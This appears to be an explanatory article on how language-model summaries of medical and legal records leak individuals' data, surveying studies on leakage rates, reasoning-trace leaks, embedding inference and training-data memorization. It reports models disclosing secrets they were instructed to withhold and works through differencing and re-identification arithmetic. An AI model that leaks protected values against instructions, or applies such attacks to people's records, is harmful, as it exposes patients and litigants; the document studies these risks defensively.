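# Summarizing Sensitive Records with Language Models Without Exposing Individual Values

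## What a summary of sensitive records is, and how a value can escape from it

A summary of sensitive records is a short text that condenses documents the law protects, such as medical notes, court files, bank statements or welfare case files. Clerks, doctors and lawyers have long written these summaries by hand. Many institutions now use a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. The model usually writes an abstractive summary, which restates the content in new words instead of copying sentences from the source.

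Summaries are often shared more widely than the records they describe. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) give examples in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* Doctors share anonymized patient summaries for research, researchers use condensed clinical narratives to match patients to trials, and courts publish anonymized opinions for legal scholars. Each text has to keep enough of the record to be useful. But the record consists of raw values, which are the individual entries as the institution stored them (a name, a date, a test result, an account balance), and the reader may have no right to see some of them.

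An example from the same work shows how much a summary can leave out. The source describes a 50-year-old patient, given the invented name "Mr. Sanchez", who entered hospital on a stated date in 2023 with a large bowel obstruction and had had surgery in 2020. The summary that a person wrote for sharing omits the name, the age and both dates, but it keeps the obstruction and the recent surgery, so a colleague could still learn something from it.

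### Forty discharge notes and three readers

A hypothetical hospital department has 40 discharge notes, the documents doctors write when a patient goes home. One is about a 43-year-old retired engineer from a small town who has a rare disease. The note also contains the patient's name, record number, admission and discharge dates, laboratory results, and a few lines about family and work.

The department wants a language model to write summaries for three readers. The doctor who will keep treating the engineer needs a summary of that one note. An outside researcher who studies the disease asks for the same summary. A manager wants a summary of all 40 notes, to see how long patients stay and why they return.

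The doctor and the researcher would each receive a single-record summary, which summarizes the documents about one person. The manager would receive a collection summary, which describes what many people's records have in common. A collection summary can be useful without exposing any one patient, but every useful sentence in a single-record summary is about the engineer, so hiding everything about the engineer would leave it empty.

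The details in a note also differ in how they identify a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 guidance on government datasets, defines a direct identifier as an attribute that identifies someone by itself. The engineer's name and record number are direct identifiers. A quasi-identifier, such as age, town or occupation, fits many people and can single one out only when combined with others. Agencies learned how important quasi-identifiers are after releasing files of individual records in the 1990s. They had removed names and Social Security numbers, but researchers could still identify some of the people by combining the remaining values.

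### From the record to the reader

The engineer's data sits in several places between the hospital's archive and the reader of the summary, and it can escape from any of them.

| Stage | What sits there | How a value can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The full discharge note | An employee opens it without needing to, or a thief copies it |
| Prompt | The note and the instruction to summarize it | Someone pastes in more notes, or more of each note, than the task needs |
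| Model provider | The prompt, on another company's servers | The provider's staff see it, an intruder takes it, or the provider trains a model on it |
| Logs | Copies of prompts and answers | The copies outlive the task |
| Intermediate files | Redacted versions, drafts, lists of details to remove | Someone stores or forwards a draft that still holds raw values |
| Summary | The finished text | The text contains a protected value, openly or in disguise |
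| Reader | The summary and whatever the reader already knows | The reader combines the two, or passes the text on |

A hospital that runs the model on its own computers drops the provider from this list and keeps everything else.

Intermediate files are easy to forget, and some of them come from attempts to protect the patient. Hughes and colleagues tested a procedure in which the model writes an ordinary summary and then removes the identifiers, which leaves behind a draft that still contains them. In another procedure, the model answers questions about the personal details in the document and then uses the answers to write the summary. Those answers can list exactly the values the hospital wants to hide.

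In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example of who might obtain a stray copy. A research institute has strong security but still assumes that its table of patient data may leak over a long period. The possible holders it considers are its own authorized staff, people who receive the file by mistake, hackers, public authorities, and anyone who gets the data from one of these. The guidelines also mention friends, colleagues and neighbours. They rarely have access to the data, but they know things about the patient that a hacker does not, and there are many of them in a small town.

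The provider's row in the table relies on the distinction between training a model and prompting it. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. When a hospital employee later submits a prompt, the model computes an answer from the prompt and the parameters without changing the parameters. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, makes the same distinction.

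A model can therefore expose a value in two ways. The first is memorization, where the model stores a piece of its training data, which can then appear in an answer to someone with no connection to the hospital. The second is input leakage, where a protected value passes from the document in the prompt into the model's output. If the engineer's name appears in the researcher's summary, that is input leakage, even if the name was never in the training data.

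*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that memorization received outsized attention, while leakage from the context at the time of use was among the underexplored threats. Context leakage is the more immediate risk for someone who summarizes records, since the values are in the prompt. But a model could also memorize those values if the provider captures an input, such as a discharge note, and uses it for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, lists this capture and reuse of sensitive inputs among the known risks.

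### Five kinds of leak

The most obvious way for a value to escape is verbatim copying, as when the note contains the engineer's record number and the summary repeats it. If the hospital has a list of the values it wants to protect, ordinary software can search the summary for them. But discharge notes are mostly free text, and names turn up in places that no list anticipates. NIST warns that finding identifiers in free text always takes knowledge of the field. It cites a news report that the Dallas police published online the names of six people who had complained of sexual assault.

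A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the information. If the note gives the engineer's haemoglobin as 7.1 grams per decilitre and the summary reads "severe anaemia", a search for "7.1" finds nothing, but the reader still learns what the number meant. A paraphrase can also reveal an identity. NIST gives the example of a program that replaces the name George Washington with the word PRESIDENT. Abstractive summaries are especially prone to this kind of leak because the model produces them by rewording the source.

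A summary can identify someone without naming them by combining details that each look harmless alone. A town of 2,500 people might have thirty residents aged 43. Perhaps one or two of them are engineers, and an engineer who has already retired is very likely the only one. If the summary also mentions a rare disease, a neighbour could recognise the person. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. It describes identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently.

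Re-identification means working out whom a record or statement concerns after the identifiers are removed. It can involve a second source that the hospital holding the records has never seen. NIST gives the example of a set of medical test results that has no names but still includes the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a separate list of rooms, times and names can match the two and put a name to every result.

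A summary can let a reader work out whether a given person's record was among the data, which is called membership inference. Suppose the manager's summary mentions that one of the 40 patients had the rare disease. A neighbour who already knew of the engineer's illness now has good reason to think that the engineer was a patient in this department. The EDPB gives a mild example, in which someone infers from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex is a member. For a clinic that treats addiction or HIV, the same inference would disclose a diagnosis.

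A reader who knows that a person is in the group also learns whatever the summary reports about every member. If it reports that all 40 patients tested positive for a resistant bacterium, someone who knows that the engineer was one of them learns the engineer's test result. The EDPB describes a manager who receives only the totals from an anonymous staff survey. Everyone on the team took part and nobody gave the company culture more than three points out of five, so the manager learns that each of them is critical of it.

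The fifth kind is the subtraction of one summary from another, and it takes some arithmetic.

### How two harmless averages give away one patient

Say that the model summarizes the department's notes for the manager when there are 39 of them, and the average stay is 6.0 days. Then the engineer goes home. The department adds the fortieth note, the model writes a new summary, and the average stay is now 6.5 days. The manager, or anyone else with both texts, can calculate:

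- 39 patients × 6.0 days = 234 days in total
- 40 patients × 6.5 days = 260 days in total
- 260 − 234 = 26 days

The engineer stayed 26 days. Neither summary contains that number, and a reviewer who checked each summary separately would approve both. In general, if n − 1 people have an average of a, and the average becomes b when one more person joins them, the newcomer's value is nb − (n − 1)a.

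Rounding gives only limited protection in a small group. If the averages above are rounded and stays last whole days, the first total is between 233 and 235 and the second is between 258 and 261. The engineer's stay is then between 23 and 28 days, still far above the department's average of about six. With 4,000 patients, the same rounding would leave an uncertainty of hundreds of days and hide the engineer's stay completely. But that protection comes only from the group's size, and it disappears when the summary gives exact counts.

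In the lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks*, Wu (2021) shows how two counts can together reveal one person's condition. An employer asks its health insurer how many employees who joined before a certain date have a stigmatizing condition, then asks again with the date moved one day later. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person joined on that day, the employer knows that person has the condition. The common precaution of suppressing small numbers, for instance by reporting "less than 5" in place of 1, does nothing here because both counts are large. A language model that writes summaries on request makes this comparison easy, since a user can ask for a summary of patients who went home before 12 September and then of those who went home before 13 September.

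A summary can expose an individual value even if it reports ranges instead of exact figures. NIST imagines a school that publishes the number of pupils at each reading level in ranges of ten. On 1 October, the range for pupils above grade level is 20–29. One new pupil arrives, and on 1 November that range is 30–39 while the others are unchanged, so the new pupil probably reads above grade level.

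The two figures can come from different kinds of document. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team are paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, which the published total alone doesn't reveal. To tell whether a new summary is safe, a hospital would therefore have to know which earlier summaries the reader has kept.

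Subtraction is the simplest of a larger family of attacks. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers reconstruction attacks, which use published statistics to estimate a value for every individual in the data. In Wu's small example from a census table, three men have a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. Their ages must add up to 132 and the middle one is 30, so the other two add up to 102. Given that nobody is older than 125, this table alone narrows more than 300,000 possible combinations of ages to 30.

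Some inferences from a summary are not leaks. The EDPB notes that one could infer that a man named Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour, but this inference doesn't depend on any data about Connor. The guidelines propose checking for a leak by producing the output with and without the person's record and seeing whether the inference still works. If a summary of thousands of patients reported that people with the engineer's disease usually stay about four weeks, leaving out the engineer's record would change little. The same sentence would be a leak in a summary of the department with 40 notes, because the engineer is the only patient there with the disease, so the "usual" stay is the engineer's own.

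### Why the doctor may read what the researcher may not

The comparison shows whether a text depends on the engineer's data, but not whether a particular reader ought to have that data. The best-known theory on that question comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that protecting privacy means keeping the movement of information in line with the norms of the setting it comes from. In an everyday example from *Privacy*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, most patients accept that one doctor passes their medical file to another, but would object to the doctor selling that file to a marketing firm.

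Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists the five features the theory uses to describe a flow of information: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. A transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, and Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, gives several examples. Confidentiality forbids the recipient to pass the information on. Consent requires the subject's agreement. Disclosure can also be compulsory, as when a witness answers under oath. Friends confide in each other, but a patient who describes symptoms does not expect the physician to reply in kind. On this view, theories that define privacy as control over one's own information focus on one transmission principle among many.

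One sentence in the engineer's summary reads, "A 43-year-old retired engineer from the town, with the disease, spent 26 days on the ward." When it goes to the treating doctor, the engineer is the subject, the department is the sender, and the information is medical and personal. The engineer gave the hospital these facts to get treatment, and the doctor needs them to provide it. Even the occupation may matter if the work involved solvents. Confidentiality forbids sharing the sentence further. Without that rule, Nissenbaum explains, someone with a stigmatized condition might not seek care.

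If the same sentence goes to the researcher, the subject, the sender and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient is now a stranger who plays no part in the treatment. The engineer has not agreed to the transfer, and age, town, occupation and disease together are enough to identify them. Sending the sentence is therefore a breach even if the researcher never tells anyone. The hospital could fix this by asking the engineer for consent, which changes the transmission principle, or by leaving out the town and occupation and giving a broader age range, which changes the information. The manager should not receive the sentence either, despite working in the same hospital, because planning beds requires the department's figures and not the engineer's details. HIPAA and the GDPR, the main American and European laws here, set their own rules, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) cautions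 that the legal idea of "purpose" does not correspond exactly to Nissenbaum's features.

Critics can fairly say that the theory favours existing practice, since it measures every change against established norms. Nissenbaum partly agrees, and treats a departure from the norms as a warning sign that calls for asking whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting, in this case healing people. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) applies the same standard to the norms themselves, which are legitimate so far as they support those purposes, and it concedes that some flows of information may have no norm at all. Sending records from a hospital to a model provider seems to be such a case, because patients have had centuries to form expectations about doctors but only a few years to form any about a company that processes discharge notes on its servers.

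Putting the theory into software is harder still. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it "a distant ideal", largely because social norms are difficult to pin down and neither statutes nor surveys of users' preferences capture them fully. Language models do not reliably judge who should receive information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it. A hospital's request often gives the model less context than those conversations did. If the prompt contains only the engineer's note and the words "summarize this", nothing in it shows whether the summary is for the doctor or the researcher,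 so the model has no basis for writing them different summaries.

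## How often models copy protected values into their summaries

A model may include details in a summary even when the prompt tells it to leave them out. Hughes and colleagues measured how often this happens with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they asked for a plain summary of a hospital record, the model repeated about 20% of the identifying words. When they added a list of details to withhold, the share fell to 3%, but 71% of the summaries still contained at least one identifying word. Someone could honestly cite the 3% figure to report that the instruction works, or the 71% figure to report that it fails.

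### Real records with invented patients

Researchers can rarely run this test on genuine records, because hospitals and courts remove names before releasing the records. Hughes and colleagues instead added invented personal details to documents from two anonymized collections, Discharge Me! (US hospital records) and AsyLex (Canadian refugee cases). For each document, a program generated a fictional person with a name, age, gender, race, birth date, birthplace and address, and GPT-4o worked those details into the text. The researchers read 200 of the results to set a quality threshold and dropped documents below it.

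The hospital records average about 1,800 words and 61 identifying details, and their reference summaries average 375 words. The refugee cases are longer, averaging about 2,400 words, but contain only 13 such details, and their summaries average 20 words.

Six models summarized the documents: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, and four models from the Llama and Qwen families that anyone can download. Each model worked under six kinds of prompt:

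- **Plain request:** summarize the document.
- **Instruction:** summarize it without revealing ages, dates, locations, names or gender.
- **Instruction with examples:** the same, preceded by sample summaries that contain no identifiers.
- **Anonymize, then summarize:** the model rewrites the document without identifiers, then summarizes the rewritten version.
- **Summarize, then anonymize:** the model writes an ordinary summary, then removes the identifiers from it.
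- **Questions first:** the model answers questions about which personal details the document contains, then uses the answers to write a private summary.

### Three ways to count a leak

The researchers used three measures, two of which are simple fractions. They count in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

- Private token ratio = private tokens that reach the summary ÷ private tokens in the source
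- Leaked documents ratio = summaries with at least one private token ÷ all source documents

The third measure, the true positive rate, counts a private detail only if it appears in both the source and the summary, so details the model made up are excluded. It lets the researchers compare types of detail, such as names and locations.

Suppose the retired engineer's discharge note contains 60 private tokens and the summary repeats three of them. The private token ratio is 5%. If the model repeats something private in its summaries of 20 of the department's 40 notes, the leaked documents ratio is 50%. The private token ratio will be low for short summaries, since a 20-word text can't fit 60 private tokens. The leaked documents ratio counts a stray "she" and a full name the same. A hospital that has promised to release no identifiers at all needs the leaked documents ratio and a check of what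 leaked.

### Instructions, order and examples

The table gives the leaked documents ratio, in percent, for the two commercial models and the largest downloadable one.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-Chat, hospital | GPT-4o, hospital | Llama 70B, hospital | DeepSeek-Chat, asylum | GPT-4o, asylum | Llama 70B, asylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | >99 | >99 | 92 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Instruction | 47 | 71 | 90 | 66 | 86 | 71 |
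| Instruction with examples | 62 | 74 | 90 | 46 | 82 | 54 |
| Anonymize, then summarize | 88 | 84 | 71 | 43 | 70 | 24 |
| Summarize, then anonymize | 72 | 75 | 84 | 21 | 67 | 25 |
| Questions first | 84 | 83 | 57 | 67 | 84 | 34 |

An instruction is not enough. Its best result in this table was 47%, for DeepSeek-Chat on hospital records. On the same records, DeepSeek-Chat's private token ratio fell from 13% to 2%, but Llama 70B's fell only from 16% to 14%.

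Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is better to anonymize after summarizing than before. This held for the two commercial models in both collections, and DeepSeek-Chat's leak rate on the asylum cases was half as high when it summarized first. One likely reason is that a short text contains fewer identifiers for the model to find. But on the hospital records, Llama 70B did better when it anonymized first, and DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o leaked in fewer summaries with the bare instruction than with either two-step procedure.

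Worked examples also had mixed effects. They increased the two commercial models' leakage in hospital records, especially for DeepSeek-Chat, and reduced it in asylum cases. Length may again partly explain this, because a model that imitates long hospital summaries writes more and has more chances to copy a protected value.

The researchers also fine-tuned the downloadable models on pairs of documents and anonymized summaries. With the plain privacy instruction, this cut the small Llama model's leak rate on asylum cases from 88% of summaries to under 1%. On hospital records, the fine-tuned small Llama leaked in 99% of summaries with the same instruction, and only the questions-first prompt lowered the rate, to 11%. On asylum cases, that prompt raised the rate to 97%. Some of the published figures for the small and large fine-tuned Llamas are identical to the second decimal, which suggests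 a copying error, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But the rates differ too much between prompts to assume that a model fine-tuned and tested with one prompt will protect private values with another.

### Doctors and a blinded check

To see what people can achieve, Hughes and colleagues asked two doctors to write private summaries of 74 of the hospital records. Measured by true positive rate, their summaries revealed no dates, locations, names or races, but revealed gender at a rate of 4% because the doctors used pronouns.

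| Writer | Dates | Gender | Locations | Names | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2% | 16.3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 70B | 0% | 26.4% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Even in the version published in 2025, the text does not match two of these cells. It gives Llama's rate for locations as 12% and describes GPT-4o as still prone to leaking names. Either way, the doctors did best, and the models came close to them on dates and race.

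A second check covered 100 documents, each summarized by both DeepSeek-Chat and the fine-tuned Llama 70B. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written which summary, looked for identifiers from the source, and a third person settled disagreements. They found no identifiers in either summary for 95 documents, and for the other five, only the Llama summary contained any.

The abstract of the same paper states that language models "frequently leak" personal information. This differs from the annotators' findings partly because the abstract covers every model and prompt, including small models and plain requests, while the annotators saw only summaries from the two models that had leaked least.

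That does not explain everything, though. The automatic count found leaks in 47% of DeepSeek-Chat's hospital summaries and 21% of its asylum summaries under its best prompt. If those figures were right, the annotators should have found many leaks in the 100 DeepSeek summaries they checked, but they found none. The two checks used somewhat different lists, as GPT-4o, which did the automatic count, was told to flag ages, while the annotators' question named dates, gender, names, race and locations. The annotators may also have missed some leaks. One published example of a leak is a DeepSeek-Chat summary that gives a person's name, which seems inconsistent with a count of zero unless that summary was not among the 100 they checked.

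The best models, when well prompted, probably seldom print a name or address but often include a smaller detail, such as an age. Even so, finding no leaks in a sample of 100 summaries is weak evidence for a hospital that writes thousands. If the true leak rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still show no leaks about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At a 3% leak rate, about 300 of every 10,000 summaries would contain a leak.

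The annotators also found 13 cases of identifiers that were not in the source, more than twice the number of real leaks. The fine-tuned Llama produced part of a patient record, including a name, that was not in its input. Invented identifiers may not expose anyone, but readers cannot tell them from real ones.

### What the counts miss

In the examples that Hughes and colleagues checked by hand, both GPT-4o and Presidio, a widely used program for finding personal data, missed pronouns, even though GPT-4o's instructions for detection listed "he" and "she". The true rate for gender is therefore probably higher than the published one.

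None of the three measures has a category for family history, occupation or diagnosis. One DeepSeek-Chat summary described a retired engineer who lived with a spouse and had a mother with urosepsis (a severe infection that starts in the urinary tract) and a father with heart failure. One annotator considered the family history identifying, because a combination of parents' illnesses could help someone work out who the patient is. A summary of the hypothetical engineer's note could mention the retirement, the former job and the rare disease and still get a perfect score, although a neighbour would recognise the patient.

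The detector adds its own errors. GPT-4o wrote the fictional identities into the documents, summarized some of them, and then judged all the summaries, so it could miss the same kind of detail at every stage. Automatic scoring can work well, though. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of fifteen recent models that operate computers on a user's behalf, two scoring models agreed on 99.8% of scenarios. The scores also closely matched human judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The summary study's closest equivalent to these checks is its blinded comparison, and the result disagreed with GPT-4o's flags.

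A text can give away a secret without containing any word that a detector could flag. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this by giving models a secret word, telling them not to reveal it, and having them write a story. Guesses between two possible words, based on Grok 4's stories, were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers told the model to actively hide the word, the guesses were right only 30% of the time, but this is no safer because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the guess and be right 70% of the time. The leak is slight, and attempts to name Grok's word outright succeeded once in 30 tries. But a patient's record contains many related facts, which give a reader more clues than a single word does.

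### A secret in the minutes

Hughes and colleagues gave their models a fixed list of things to withhold. Models often have no such list, and whether a fact is private depends on who will read the summary. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this situation with meetings, using models that are now several generations old.

GPT-4 wrote 20 meeting transcripts for the test. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting with a fifth person. The model being tested is told to summarize the whole transcript for all the attendees and to preserve privacy. A good summary would include the information everyone needs and leave out the secret.

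GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and omitted the public fact in 10%. ChatGPT revealed the secret in 57% and omitted the public fact in 27%. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret in only 9%, but it omitted the public fact in 64%, so its low disclosure rate came largely from including less information.

The researchers ran every transcript ten times. For 80% of the transcripts, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once. Likewise, each time a clerk asks for a new version because a summary reads badly, the model has another chance to leak.

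The models revealed the secret less often when they wrote a list of tasks for the colleague alone, and GPT-4's rate fell to 29%. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that naming the reader helped, because a model that writes for "all attendees" must work out that the colleague is one of them. Naming the outside researcher as the reader of a discharge note might help in the same way. It is still a weak safeguard, given GPT-4's 29% rate.

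### When the model writes out its reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, did not reduce leaks in the meeting test. GPT-4's leak rate went from 39% to 40% and ChatGPT's from 57% to 61%, counting only leaks in the final summary. GPT-4 also omitted the public fact twice as often with this prompt.

The researchers read ChatGPT's reasoning in a related task, where a character must decide whether to tell one friend another friend's secret. In about half of the failures, the reasoning included a statement that privacy mattered, but the model still revealed the secret. In another 38%, the reasoning included the false premise that the listener already knew the secret.

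Written reasoning can also expose protected values by itself. After anonymizing an asylum case for Hughes and colleagues, DeepSeek-Chat appended a report headed "Removed PII" (personally identifiable information). The report listed the person's age, 94, and first name, Annette, which the model had correctly identified as details to remove. Software that searches the finished text for known names would catch this leak, but only if someone runs it on everything the model returns.

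In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how step-by-step reasoning affects leakage in six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. They put fictional personal data in the prompt, along with a policy against repeating it, and then requested it. They ran 100 trials per model for each of 11 types of data, once with a direct question and once with a demand for step-by-step reasoning. Average leakage rose from 52.3% with direct questions to 86.3% with reasoning. The model that leaked least, o3, went from 17% to 64%. Llama 3.3 leaked social security numbers in 4 of 100 trials when asked directly and in all 100 with reasoning.

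These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary summaries leak protected values, because the prompts asked for the values that the policy protected. The researchers also counted values in both the reasoning and the answer, so there was more text in which to find one. But the comparison shows that a model may leave protected values out of its answers and still include them in its reasoning.

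Instructing a model to keep real values out of its reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) tested reasoning models that were told to write placeholders such as "address" instead of real values. Their reasoning still contained at least one real value 19% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The models also sometimes confused their reasoning with their answer, exposing private text to the user.

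A model's reasoning can be exposed even if users never see it. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) points out that companies commonly log it, display it to developers or keep it in analytics systems. A hospital could then send out a summary with no protected values while the engineer's name, age and diagnosis remain in a log that nobody thinks of as part of a medical record.

However, reasoning can make the final text more private for some models and prompts. In tests for *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 leaked less when the prompt asked them to reason in terms of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. They also became less helpful, but leakage fell even after adjusting for that. Among the models that Hughes and colleagues tested, Llama 70B leaked in 57% of hospital summaries when it first answered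 questions about the personal details, compared with 90% when given only the bare instruction, but DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o leaked more. The reasoning is still a second document about the patient, and the hospital has to protect it like the first.

### Vectors that outlive the summary

A summarizing system can also leave behind the vectors that its language model computes while reading a prompt. Each vector is a long list of numbers that encodes a token and its context. Companies may store these vectors to search documents or monitor a system, sometimes with looser access rules than they apply to the records.

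Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested what someone could learn from a model's vectors alone. They had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 summarize hospital stays from discharge notes. For each note, they saved the vector of the last token before the model starts to write and the average vector over all the tokens in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers on 20,000 notes to guess the patient's race as the hospital had recorded it, and tested them on 2,500 notes from other patients. Both sets had equal numbers from five groups, so blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. The prompt never included the race field.

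The classifiers predicted race correctly about 23% of the time from the last token's vector and about 32% from the averaged vector. In a separate test on recorded gender, where chance is 50%, they were correct 77% of the time with the last token's vector and over 99% with the averaged vector.

Guesses of race from the vector are wrong two times out of three, so they reveal little about any one patient, although they could show patterns across thousands. Guesses of gender are almost always right, but clinical notes are full of pronouns, so the vector mostly preserves information already in the text. That is enough reason to restrict access to the vector as strictly as access to the note.

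Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the information by training the model to keep writing good summaries while making race harder to predict from the last token's vector. Accuracy on that vector fell to 20.3%, close to chance, but accuracy on the averaged vector was still about 32%. When they applied the training to the averaged vector instead, accuracy on validation data stayed near 31%. A company that tested only the last token's vector but stored the averaged one would wrongly believe it had removed the information.

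The summaries also contained clues to patients' race. A classifier given only the text of the unmodified model's summaries predicted race correctly 31% of the time, compared with 30% for one given the doctors' own text. Yet fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial group. The clues presumably lie in illnesses, medicines and social circumstances, which a useful summary has to mention. When an instruction to stay neutral and avoid racial cues was added, the predictions were just as accurate, and 46% of the summaries contained words such as "race" or "racial identity".

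### What is known about current models

The models in the summary and meeting tests are out of date, and newer ones may well follow privacy instructions better. A search of 2026 preprints found no measurement of how often current models leak protected values in summaries of single medical or legal records. Liu and colleagues studied such summaries in 2026, but with models from 2024.

The test closest in form uses chatbot conversations. Clio, an Anthropic system that analyses conversations in bulk, first has a model write short descriptions of each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that these descriptions kept ages, genders, symptoms and diseases, although the prompt told the model to exclude identifying information. *CanaryBench* (2026) reports that summaries of collections leaked in 96.2% of the groups that contained a planted secret, but its summarizer copied whole sentences from the source,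 so the figure does not apply to a model that rewords the text.

Other recent tests used models as assistants. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on workplace tasks and reports privacy violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Models that passed on more of the information the task required also tended to leak more. Personal assistants built for *PrivacyBench* (2025) disclosed a user's secret in 15.8% of the conversations designed to draw it out, with averages as low as 6.3% for GPT-5-Nano. The search component gave the model documents containing secrets 63% of the time, leaving only the model to prevent their disclosure.

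These rates come from different tasks and definitions, so comparing them does not show whether models have improved since 2023. Given these rates, though, models probably still copy protected values into their summaries.

*MedPriv-Bench* (2026), the closest medical measurement, tests models that answer questions using patient information. A 100-word limit cut GPT-5-nano's leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8%, and its answers kept most of their clinical usefulness. Giving the model more documents raised leakage only moderately. If word limits reduce leakage in summaries too, a strict limit is one of the easiest precautions a hospital can take, though 14.8% is still far too high for a text that goes to an outside researcher.

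## Memorization of records used in training

A summary can contain a protected value that was never in the prompt. If a hospital has trained its summarizer on old records, the model may put one patient's details into another patient's summary.

Suppose the department fine-tunes a model on its 40 discharge notes, each paired with a summary that a doctor wrote. For each pair, the training software gives the model the note and the beginning of the summary, then checks how much probability the model assigns to the doctor's next token. It adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

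Loss = −Σ log p(next token of the doctor's summary | the note, the summary so far)

The software usually goes through all the pairs several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Many summaries contain a phrase like "discharged in stable condition", so no single patient has much influence on how the model uses it. But only the engineer's summary mentions the rare disease, so whatever the model learns about how to continue after that disease's name comes from one person.

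A year later, a teacher with the same disease is discharged, and the model's summary includes "long exposure to solvents". That detail was in the engineer's note, not the teacher's. Including it exposes information about the engineer and is a medical error about the teacher. A reviewer who compares the summary with the teacher's note would notice that the detail is unsupported, but would probably assume the model made it up.

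### Memorization, overfitting and lucky guesses

Researchers use two main definitions of memorization, both set out in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). A training passage is extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model produces the rest of the passage when given its exact opening. To test the engineer's note for discoverable memorization, the hospital would enter the note's first 50 tokens and compare the output with the text that follows them.

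*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on total memorization, because outsiders rarely have the true opening of a training record. It treats the results of extraction attacks as a loose lower bound, because testers can't try every possible prompt.

A single attempt can also miss a memorized passage. Many tests use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, but deployed models usually choose tokens with some randomness. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) finds that greedy tests underestimate how much repeated sampling can extract. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing it at least once in 100 attempts.

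Memorization differs from overfitting, in which further training makes a model worse on new examples. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a medical model to diagnose patients and tested it after every epoch. By the third or fourth epoch, the model reproduced substantially more training text, while its performance on new patients kept improving until the seventh. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would therefore not have prevented memorization.

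A correct output can also be a lucky guess. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, gave models the text that came just before a name in German hospital records. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 13 names correctly before it was fine-tuned on those records and 8 afterward. Without the earlier count, the 8 correct names could have been mistaken for memorized ones.

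### Planting a secret and measuring its exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the canary test, in which a developer plants an invented secret in the training data and later checks whether the model gives it a higher probability than the alternatives. Choosing the secret at random makes it easier to rule out a lucky guess. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, the model gave that number a higher probability than any other, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

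The test has four steps:

1. Choose a secret at random from a known set of possibilities and put it in the training data.
2. Train the model as usual.
3. Have the model assign a probability to every possible secret in the same sentence, and sort them from most to least probable.
4. Find the planted secret's rank and compute its exposure:

Exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the hospital adds an invented patient whose summary includes a random four-digit locker code, one of 10,000 possible codes. After training, the model gives 39 codes a higher probability than the planted one, so its rank is 40. The exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(40) = 13.29 − 5.32 = 7.97. Someone who tried codes from most to least probable according to the model would find the right one on the 40th attempt, compared with about the 5,000th for someone guessing at random.

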